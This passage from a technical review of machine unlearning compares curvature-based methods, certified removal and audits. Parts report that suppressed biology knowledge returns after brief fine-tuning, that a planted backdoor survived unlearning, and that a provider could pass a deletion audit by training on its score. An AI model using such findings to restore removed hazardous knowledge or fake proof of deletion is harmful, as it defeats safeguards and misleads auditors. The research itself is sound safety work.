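The suppression was also easy to reverse. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps, with eight examples per step. Training on harmless virology and biology papers restored nearly all of the original biology score, whether the model had been unlearned with K-FADE or another method. Even general Wikipedia text returned the RMU and ELM models to their original scores, though the K-FADE model regained less. A model that had never learned the material would be unlikely to reach those scores so quickly, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

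A company that controls its own model can add the saved Δ again after fine-tuning. Doing so lowered the biology score even for a model fine-tuned on some of the forget set, and K-FADE's Δ worked better than RMU's or ELM's.

### Does K-FADE rule out sampled Hessian products?

McKinney and colleagues do not use Hessian-vector products, arguing that large models would require small batches, so the solver would protect the model's behaviour on only part of the retained data. This is a real risk when the solver uses one small fixed sample.

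The argument is less convincing against LiSSA, which covers many batches. K-FADE also relies on a sample. For biology, it fitted the curvature on 4,000 Wikipedia sequences of 512 tokens each. Klochkov and Liu's OPT experiment used the same number of tokens, in 1,000 batches of four 512-token sequences.

McKinney and colleagues didn't include LiSSA or a Krylov solver in their comparison, so their results can't settle the matter. A direct test would run conjugate gradient on K-FADE's 4,000 sequences, scale the result the same way, and compare the side effects at equal forgetting. The two approaches also combine well, as in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner.

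McKinney and colleagues compared several curvature estimates on Phi-1.5, a smaller language model, taking one step on TOFU's 10% forget set. They tried the identity matrix (no curvature), a diagonal estimate, K-FAC and EK-FAC, each with a range of step sizes. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed similarly, and both gave much better forget quality than the diagonal estimate for the same change in retained behaviour. The diagonal estimate could also reach high forget quality, but only with much more damage to the rest of the model.

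They also fitted EK-FAC on the forget and retain sets together, which generally increased the side effects. This favours using the Hessian of the retain set alone, as the Newton step does, over the Hessian of both sets, as the influence step does.

Fitting the full EK-FAC estimate took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning, so the method would save no time on a single deletion request. Using K-FAC, or fitting EK-FAC on fewer examples, was faster and lost little quality. EK-FAC fitted on 900 examples took about as long as SimNPO, which makes ten passes through the forget set. The saving is larger when several requests share one fit.

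### Diagonal estimates

A diagonal estimate stores one curvature value per weight, so it takes no more memory than the model, but it ignores every interaction between weights. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1 and their interaction is 0.9. For g = (1, −1), the exact solution is (10, −10), while the diagonal estimate gives (1, −1), a tenth of the right length. For g = (1, 1), the exact solution is (0.53, 0.53), while the diagonal estimate gives (1, 1), nearly twice the right length, so no single step size can correct both errors.

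SOUL (Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses a diagonal estimate of the Hessian inside an optimiser that takes many unlearning steps. In McKinney and colleagues' test on TOFU, it scored close to zero on forget quality, although its utility was slightly higher than K-FADE's. Its ROUGE on the forget set was near zero because it answered some questions about the removed authors with strings of Cyrillic characters, which a retrained model would not do.

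This doesn't prove that the diagonal estimate was to blame, because SOUL also differs from K-FADE in its loss and number of steps, and McKinney and colleagues ran it with its default settings. They point out that the SOUL paper reported better forget quality because it used a different measure. The Phi-1.5 experiment is stronger evidence against diagonal estimates because it compared them with K-FAC within a single method.

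In *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Kudelya and Shirnin (2025) also used a diagonal estimate, to unlearn documents and personal details from OLMo, a language model with 7 billion weights. They divided each component of the forget set's gradient by the average squared gradient on retained data plus damping, and then fine-tuned with a second-order optimiser. Their most conservative setting kept general-knowledge accuracy at 48.3%. But all three settings scored 0 on the competition's membership inference measure, where higher is better and plain gradient ascent scored 0.912. The update printed in the paper subtracts the scaled gradient, which would train the model further on the forget set. If their code did the same, that could help explain the zero scores.

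### How much accuracy in the curvature matters

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each simplification reduces accuracy. They trained fully connected networks, small enough for exact calculation, on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 times on random halves of the data and scored each curvature estimate by how well it ranked the effects of leaving data out.

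The exact Hessian scored about the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix or slightly better. The layer-wise Gauss-Newton matrix came next, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. To measure each estimate's error, Hong and colleagues solved the system with it, multiplied the solution by the exact Hessian, and calculated how far the result was from the original gradient. This error is the squared relative residual, the kind of quantity many solvers use to decide when to stop.

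The next table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total increase in error and the total loss of score between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, in a network with eight layers:

| Simplification | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of lost score, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost score, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
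| Ignoring links between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

(The negative share is a slight improvement in the score.)

The residual was a poor predictor of how much each simplification lowered the score. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the links between layers added only 8% of the error but caused nearly half of the drop in score. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix barely changed the residual but caused most of the drop in score.

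Conjugate gradient with Gauss-Newton products avoids the last three simplifications, because each product includes every interaction within and between layers. In the well-trained network, those three caused about 95% of the lost score. This is the best experimental argument here for using an iterative solver, either alone or to correct EK-FAC's answer. However, the networks had a tiny fraction of a language model's weights, and Hong and colleagues did not edit any weights to remove data. They also used no damping and discarded eigenvalues with magnitude below 0.0001, which could affect the ranking.

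Their results differ from McKinney and colleagues' on the eigenvalue correction, which mattered in the digit networks but made little difference on Phi-1.5. One possible reason is that K-FADE tries many step lengths, which can compensate for an error in the overall scale of the curvature.

### Solving for outputs instead of weights

*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) makes the system smaller without approximating the curvature any further. The method applies to models whose outputs change almost linearly with the weights during training, and assumes a penalty on the distance from the starting weights.

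At the optimum of such a model, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the training examples. The trained weights therefore equal the starting weights plus a combination of the gradients of the model's outputs on those examples. The same is true of the retrained weights, so the difference between the two is

Δ = Jᵀc

where J has one row for each output on each training example, containing the derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. The unknown vector c has one number per row, however many weights the model has.

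The retrained weights contain no contribution from the forget set, so the entries of c for those examples must exactly cancel their old contribution, which is known from the trained model. Conjugate gradient then only has to find the entries for the retain set, using products with JJᵀ, the matrix of inner products between output gradients. If JJᵀ is already in memory, an iteration doesn't have to run the network. The system to solve gets smaller as the forget set grows.

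Sun and Valaee tested the dual method on linearised versions of two small networks. One was a digit classifier with about 2.9 million weights, trained on 2,000 images with ten outputs each, so its dual system has at most 20,000 unknowns and JJᵀ takes 1.6 GB in 32-bit numbers. The other was a convolutional network trained on 2,000 photographs from two classes. They removed 10% to 90% of the digit images, and of one class of photographs. The dual method was generally faster than conjugate gradient on the weights and came about as close to the retrained model. The timings assume JJᵀ is already computed and stored.

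This advantage disappears for language models because they have so many outputs. Llama-2 assigns a score to each of 32,000 possible tokens at every position, so one sequence of 512 tokens adds 16 million unknowns. With 428 such sequences, the dual system would have more unknowns than the model has weights. JJᵀ would take about a petabyte of memory for one sequence. The method suits a large model fine-tuned to choose among a few labels. With 1,000 examples and four labels, there are at most 4,000 unknowns and JJᵀ takes 64 MB, even if the model has billions of weights.

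The other limit is the linearity assumption. Sun and Valaee trained a nonlinear network to tell 3s from 8s, with penalties of different strengths. A strong penalty kept the network close to its linear version, and both the dual method and conjugate gradient on the weights then matched retraining well, but test accuracy fell. With a weak penalty, both methods became unreliable. Sun and Valaee suggest that fine-tuned models are a promising case, since fine-tuning may leave the weights close to where they started, but they did not test one.

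## Errors that a better solution does not remove, and certified removal

Solving the linear system more accurately would not have helped in Sun and Valaee's weakly penalised network, because the system no longer described the network well. This mismatch occurs to some degree in every deep network and limits the benefit of a more accurate solver.

### How much of the gap the solver causes

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with retraining after deleting a single random training example, and repeated this for 20 examples per model. Between retraining and the influence estimate they placed four intermediate calculations, changing one thing at a time, and measured how far the model's outputs on the training data moved at each stage. This splits the disagreement into five parts:

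- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random weights and continuing from the trained ones. The two reach the same place if the loss has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss has many.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which is equivalent to adding a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖² for moving away from the trained weights.
- The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops early. Further training then changes the model even if nobody deletes anything, and an influence estimate leaves that change out.
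- The linearisation error comes from treating the outputs as linear in the weights and the loss as quadratic in the outputs.
- The solver error is the difference between the solution of the resulting linear system and the solver's answer.

The sizes below are distances between outputs, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
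|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The solver contributes about 2% of the transformer's total error and less than 1% for the other networks. But Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 to 10,000 steps and averaged five runs, so these figures are weak evidence about a conjugate gradient run that stops after ten iterations. The linearisation error is also small, partly because deleting one example barely changes the weights.

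Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps instead of errors because they think influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. In their view, the functions estimate how the model would change if it had to fit the deleted example less well while keeping its other predictions and staying near its current weights. On five networks trained on MNIST, influence estimates of the change in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the change when the model was adjusted this way, and −0.55 to 0.45 with the change after retraining from scratch.

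That is a reasonable defence of influence functions for finding mislabelled data, but it helps less with unlearning, where the result is judged against retraining. No method could close the gap entirely, because two retraining runs with different random starting weights would also disagree with each other. The non-convergence gap may be smaller in an ordinary unlearning test, since Bae and colleagues trained their comparison models for 50% more epochs than the original.

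They also continued training both with and without the deleted example and took the difference, which cancels most of the effect of the extra training. On four datasets, influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary continued training. This matters for the choice of right-hand side because only the −g_r form of the Newton step includes the extra training.

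Increasing the damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but widened the proximity gap. A stronger weight penalty during training reduced all five parts of the error.

### From the residual to the retained gradient

Retraining to convergence brings the gradient of the retain set's loss to zero. The gradient that remains after an unlearning step therefore measures how incomplete the unlearning is, and it has a simple relation to the solver's residual.

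Moving from w\* to w\* + Δ changes the gradient by the curvature along the way:

∇L_r(w\* + Δ) = g_r + H_rΔ + (the effect of H_r changing along the step)

The solver was trying to satisfy H_rΔ = −g_r, so its residual is r = −g_r − H_rΔ, and the first two terms add up to −r. The third depends on M, the limit on how fast the Hessian changes that cubic regularisation also uses. A fraction t of the way along the step, the Hessian has changed by at most Mt‖Δ‖, which changes the gradient at a rate of at most Mt‖Δ‖². Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

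‖∇L_r(w\* + Δ)‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + (M/2)‖Δ‖²

With damping, the solver solves (H_r + γI)Δ = −g_r. Even an exact solution then leaves H_rΔ + g_r = −γΔ, so damping alone adds γ‖Δ‖ to the bound. Two common shortcuts add further terms. In the table, r is the residual of whichever system the solver was given, and H̃ is the matrix it used in place of H_r.

| Term | Cause | Do more iterations reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
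| ‖r‖ | Stopping the solver early | Yes |
| γ‖Δ‖ | Damping | No |
| (M/2)‖Δ‖² | Curvature changes along the step | No |
| ‖(H̃ − H_r)Δ‖ | A sampled or approximate Hessian | No |
| (n/n_r)‖g‖ | Using g_f when training had not converged | No |

More iterations can even increase the second and third terms, because the norm of conjugate gradient's solution grows at every step. Once ‖r‖ is well below the sum of these terms, further iterations bring little benefit. The residual is the right quantity to monitor here, although a small residual doesn't guarantee accurate weights. MINRES has an advantage by this measure because it minimises ‖r‖ directly.

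Damping shortens the step most along flat directions, so most of the gradient there remains after the update. A weight penalty included in the training loss does not have this effect, because it contributes to both the gradient and the Hessian.

Cubic regularisation sets γ to (M/2)‖Δ‖, so γ‖Δ‖ and (M/2)‖Δ‖² are equal. CuReNU's average step on FashionMNIST has length 0.36, so with M = 5 each term would be about 0.32.

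### Large groups and repeated deletions

A small change to the earlier example of 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the third term. Suppose the numbers are counts and the model estimates w, the logarithm of their rate. Each count x then contributes a loss of e^w − xw, whose second derivative, e^w, changes with w. The fitted rate is still 4, the mean, and the correct rate after deleting the 10 is 2.

At w\* = ln 4, the retained gradient is 2 and the curvature is 4, so the Newton step is −0.5. It lowers the rate to 2.43 and leaves a gradient of 0.43. The solver error is zero because the solve is just division by 4. Over this step M is 4, so the bound is 0.5, close to the actual 0.43. A second Newton step, with the gradient and Hessian recomputed, gives a rate of 2.04, and a third gives 2.0003.

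If the retained gradient had been 0.2 instead of 2, the step would have been a tenth as long and would have left a gradient of only 0.005. Dividing the step's length by ten divides this error by nearly a hundred. Larger groups usually need longer steps, so the quadratic approximation is much less accurate for them. Removing a whole class or topic also tends to need a longer step than removing the same number of random examples, because its gradients tend to point the same way and add up instead of partly cancelling.

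Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in a digit classifier. The linearisation error rose sharply as they deleted more of the training data, and the warm-start gap also grew.

Repeated deletions can accumulate error because the g_f form assumes that the model is already at an optimum. In the count example, the first Newton step leaves a gradient of 0.43. Deleting the 3 next, using only its own gradient, moves the rate to 2.16, but the correct rate is now 1.5. The remaining gradient is 0.66, almost all of it left over from the first deletion. The −g_r form recomputes the gradient over the retain set, so it also corrects the earlier error. It gives a rate of 1.66 but requires one more pass through the retained data.

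Guo and colleagues proved that, for the g_f form, the bound on the gradient after T deletions is T times the bound for one. A batch solve avoids this accumulation but requires a longer step.

Training between deletions adds another problem. Some second-order optimisers estimate curvature from a stored history of recent changes in the weights and gradients. *Form and Function* (2026) points out that this history also carries the influence of deleted data, and that clearing the affected entries is not equivalent to full unlearning. Older deletions needed stronger intervention because the data had more time to affect later updates.

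### Certified removal

A small gradient on the retained data doesn't by itself protect privacy. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which each training example has a feature that no other example has. If an example was never in the training data, the weight on its feature is exactly zero. An unlearned model that gives this feature a weight of 0.0001 is very close to the retrained model, but the nonzero weight still reveals that the example was in the training data.

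Certified removal is therefore defined in terms of probabilities. Training must involve some randomness, so that both unlearning and retraining produce a range of possible models. For every set of models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining does. With ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by about 10%, and with ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7. A weaker version lets this limit fail with a small probability δ.

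To provide the randomness, Guo and colleagues draw a random vector b before training and add bᵀw to the loss. If the retained gradient at the unlearned weights is u instead of zero, those weights are the exact optimum of retraining with b − u in place of b. If b − u was almost as likely to be drawn as b, someone who sees the weights can't tell whether they came from unlearning or retraining.

The noise b has to be large compared with the gradient it hides. If the gradient's length is at most R, each component of b needs a standard deviation of cR/ε, which gives δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is about 4.9R. The guarantee requires a theoretical bound R, rather than a measurement of the gradient after a deletion, because the noise is added before training and R must hold for every possible value of b.

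For logistic regression with feature vectors no longer than 1 and a weight penalty of strength λ, Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound for one deletion is 1/(λ²(n − 1)) when the losses are summed, not averaged. With n = 60,000 examples, the bound is 0.17 if λ = 0.01 and 17 if λ = 0.001. Guo and colleagues also derived a tighter bound from the length of the actual step and its effect on the predictions.

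Both bounds assume an exact inverse, so someone using conjugate gradient has to add the residual, multiplied by n_r to match the summed loss. The deleted example's gradient has a norm of about 1, so a relative residual of 1% adds only about 0.01 to R. With λ = 0.01, κ is at most 26, and conjugate gradient reaches that residual in at most 18 iterations.

The noise also limits how many future deletions the guarantee can cover. When the accumulated bound exceeds the R that the noise was designed for, the guarantee no longer holds and the model needs retraining. For least-squares regression, an exact Newton step leaves zero gradient and needs no noise, but for other losses it usually leaves a nonzero gradient. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reports that on NYU-Depth, a set of indoor images, the gradient after a Newton step stayed above zero even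 after long training.

In high dimensions, taking a second Newton step can reduce the noise needed for certified removal far more than computing the first step more accurately. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* derives a noise level that scales as (n_f³/n)^(2^(t−2)) for n_f deletions from n examples after t Newton steps. For one deletion from 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, this is 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two. The paper finds that the noise required after a single step damages parts of the model that should stay intact.

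Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, worked out how many Newton steps a certificate takes for linear models with losses such as logistic loss. With an ordinary squared weight penalty of strength μ, the number grows roughly as

√(n_f π / (nμ)) + a logarithmic term

where π measures how badly the original model predicts the forget set. The required accuracy and privacy level affect only the logarithm, so stricter guarantees take few extra steps. Gradient descent's count also depends only logarithmically on accuracy in this case, but that logarithm is multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the data matrix and with 1/μ. The easiest data to remove is a small group that the model already predicts well without having relied on it much.

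Their method adds noise to the finished weights instead of the training loss, with less noise in directions that the retained data determines strongly. This preserves the predictions better than adding equal noise in every direction. In the theory, each Newton step counts as one iteration, so the total computation for a large model would be the number of Newton steps multiplied by the number of conjugate gradient iterations in each step.

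### Why the guarantee weakens for deep networks

Guo and colleagues' proof relies on the loss having a single minimum, so that a model with zero gradient must be the retrained one. A deep network's gradient is zero at many minima and saddle points, so a small gradient is not enough to tell which of them retraining would have reached. Negative curvature can also send the Newton step towards a saddle point.

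Zhang, Dong and colleagues extended certified removal to deep networks in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). As Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, describe the method, it adds enough damping to make the Hessian positive definite, takes one step, and adds Gaussian noise to the resulting weights. The bound assumes a limit on how fast the Hessian changes that holds everywhere, not just near the trained weights. It also requires a limit D on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. Each weight then gets noise with a standard deviation of at least

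D √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.8D per weight, where D is the distance the noise has to mask. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector is about 4,800 times as long as D. The certificate is useful only if D is tiny. Damping doesn't make it tiny, because damping makes the linear system solvable without changing the loss that the retrained model minimises.

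Guo and Cao argue that the bound is weakest when deletion requests are biased, for example when they come mostly from one region or concern one topic. The retained data then has a different distribution from the original, the step is longer, and the method adds too much noise. They replace the single step with several shorter ones, each computed with truncated conjugate gradient or LiSSA. After each step, they compare the actual fall in the loss with the fall the quadratic model predicted. If the agreement is poor, they reject the step and try a shorter one.

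They tested biased deletions on small networks, scoring each on a 100-point scale for test predictions (micro F1):

| Data and method | Retrained | Unlearned | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single damped step | 96.77 | 92.59 | 4.18 |
| MNIST, several limited steps | 96.02 | 94.65 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10, single damped step | 78.43 | 69.15 | 9.28 |
| CIFAR-10, several limited steps | 76.79 | 73.64 | 3.15 |

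The comparison used a different retrained model for each method, which exaggerates the improvement on CIFAR-10. Even so, the unlearned model itself scored 4.5 points higher with limited steps.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. It caps the length of each step at ‖g_r‖ divided by the largest local curvature, which is the length of an ordinary gradient descent step. A Newton step is useful mainly because it can be much longer than that in flat directions. The convergence bound on distance therefore shrinks at gradient descent's rate. If the largest curvature is 10,000 times the smallest, reducing it a hundredfold could take 90,000 steps. The proof also assumes that the retrained weights lie in the same convex region as the steps, but a network retrained from new random weights will usually end up in a different region.

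Where its assumptions hold, a certificate of this kind covers a nearby minimum of a penalised loss. That may be a sensible legal or engineering target, but it is not what retraining from scratch usually means. K-FADE offers no formal guarantee, and nobody has a useful value of M or D for a language model with billions of weights.

### When training order matters

Language models make the target harder to define because they are trained in stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) considered two models that saw the same datasets in opposite orders and so ended up with different weights. They examined whether the same unlearning method, applied to both, can make both match a single retrained model.

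In linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient ascent on the forget set provably can't keep two models both close to the retrained model if they start out different along the directions spanned by the forget set's inputs. Each ascent step multiplies their difference along those directions by a number greater than 1, so the gap between their predictions eventually grows exponentially.

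Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets in sequence. One dataset taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, and its position varied from first to last. One epoch of gradient ascent on the refusals lowered the average log-probability of refusing by 14.9 in the 8-billion-weight Llama model that learned them first, and by 2.9 in the one that learned them last. In the largest Qwen model, refusals learned last became more likely after gradient ascent. The change in accuracy on school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

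The argument covers methods that use only gradients from the forget set. Yu and colleagues explicitly leave out those that use retained data, which includes the Newton step. A short calculation suggests that the choice between its two forms matters here. Suppose the loss is quadratic, and two models differ along a direction where the curvature is h_r on the retain set and h_f on the forget set. After one damped step, the difference between them is multiplied by

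- γ/(h_r + γ) for the −g_r form
- 1 + n_f h_f / (n_r(h_r + γ)) for the g_f form.

With h_r = h_f = 1, γ = 0.01 and a forget set a tenth the size of the retain set, the −g_r form leaves 1% of the difference and the g_f form increases it by 10%. If h_r is 0.001 and the other values stay the same, the −g_r form leaves 91% of the difference and the g_f form makes it ten times as large. Using the retained gradient therefore removes most of the effect of training order in steep directions but little of it in flat ones.

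Another answer is to define the target more carefully. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) studies models that learn one task after another and receive deletion requests along the way. Its target is a model retrained on the remaining tasks in their original order, so two models with different histories have different targets and the contradiction disappears. However, the unlearning method needs the history, and the paper's Hessian-based version has to store information from past tasks. A second version stores almost nothing. It relies on later training to gradually overwrite the old task and adds noise to mask what remains, which works poorly for recent tasks.

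*When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) separates Yu and colleagues' question from the related question of whether the order of deletions matters when the trained model stays the same. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) found that it does for one method of editing concepts out of language models. The order mattered more when the concepts overlapped more, and the side effects on the remaining concepts accumulated. Both results are consistent with the impossibility argument, but they add a second source of dependence on history that even a well-defined retraining target doesn't remove.

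### Checking a language model without a retrained copy

The solution to the linear system can be checked in two ways without a retrained model, though neither shows that the data's influence is gone. The first is to measure the gradient on retained examples that the solver didn't use, before and after the step. If the gradient shrinks on the solver's sample but not on these examples, the solver's sample was too small. The second is to multiply Δ by the derivatives of the model's outputs to predict how each output will change, then compare the prediction with the actual change. If they differ greatly, the step is too long for the approximation, and more iterations won't help.

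Loss is a poor measure of whether an unlearned model's outputs match the retrained model's. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) used several methods to remove single digits from a small MNIST classifier. Four of the methods gave almost the same loss on the forget set (4.37 to 4.40) and zero accuracy there, but the average difference between their outputs on that set and the retrained model's varied from 0.009 to 0.509, a 58-fold range.

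A single Newton step did worst in this test, with a difference of 0.728, although in theory it is exact for linear regression. But the comparison favours the other methods. The reference model was the original trained further on the retain set, and SimNPO, which had the smallest difference, was doing almost the same thing because its forgetting term had almost no effect. The Newton method also made only one update, while the others made 500. The result is still a reason not to trust a single long step on a nonlinear network.

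Zhao and colleagues also propose estimating, before any unlearning, which examples it will disturb. The estimate uses the inverse retained Hessian to measure how strongly a change on the forget set affects other outputs. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, a simplified version had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49 with the actual disturbance to retained examples. For forget examples, its correlations with how far the outputs ended up from those of a retrained model were 0.14 to 0.29 at best. Each example's loss or gradient length worked about as well, so the curvature added little. But the simplified version used a diagonal estimate within low-rank adapters, which omits interactions between weights. Conjugate gradient could include them, but it would need one solve for each forget example or group.

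Someone who asks for deletion may also want evidence that it happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose an audit that compares the original and unlearned models. The provider calculates how much each answer's average log-probability per token has fallen, and the audit succeeds if this fall reliably separates the data requested for deletion from the retained data. They tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, and none did well on all four criteria of this audit, forgetting, retained performance and resistance to an attacker looking for signs of deletion.

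Their remedy for methods that fail the audit is to train the unlearned model directly on the audit score until the requested answers fall by a set margin. This raised the scores of three methods by more than 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. A provider could do the same to a model that still contained the data, so passing the audit is weak evidence that the data was removed. The score measures a change in one set of answers, not the loss of the underlying information.

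The second part of their method is even further from deletion. The original model drafts an answer to each user's question, and the system rejects the draft if the audit score suggests that it contains deleted material. The answers may look like those of a retrained model, but the provider has to keep the original weights and use them for every reply. The system filters the data's influence, and anyone who obtained the weights could bypass the filter.

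Planted data gives a stronger test, because the provider knows how a model trained without it should behave. Before fine-tuning, the provider can add invented facts or a harmless trigger to the training set, then fine-tune a second copy of the model without them. The second copy serves as a retrained reference for that stage and takes a fraction of the compute of full retraining. Planted data can also reveal failures that don't show up in accuracy, as it did for HF-KCU, where the backdoor mostly survived unlearning. The planted examples have to resemble real deletion requests in number and in how often they appear. The provider must not tune the unlearning method on the examples used to test it.
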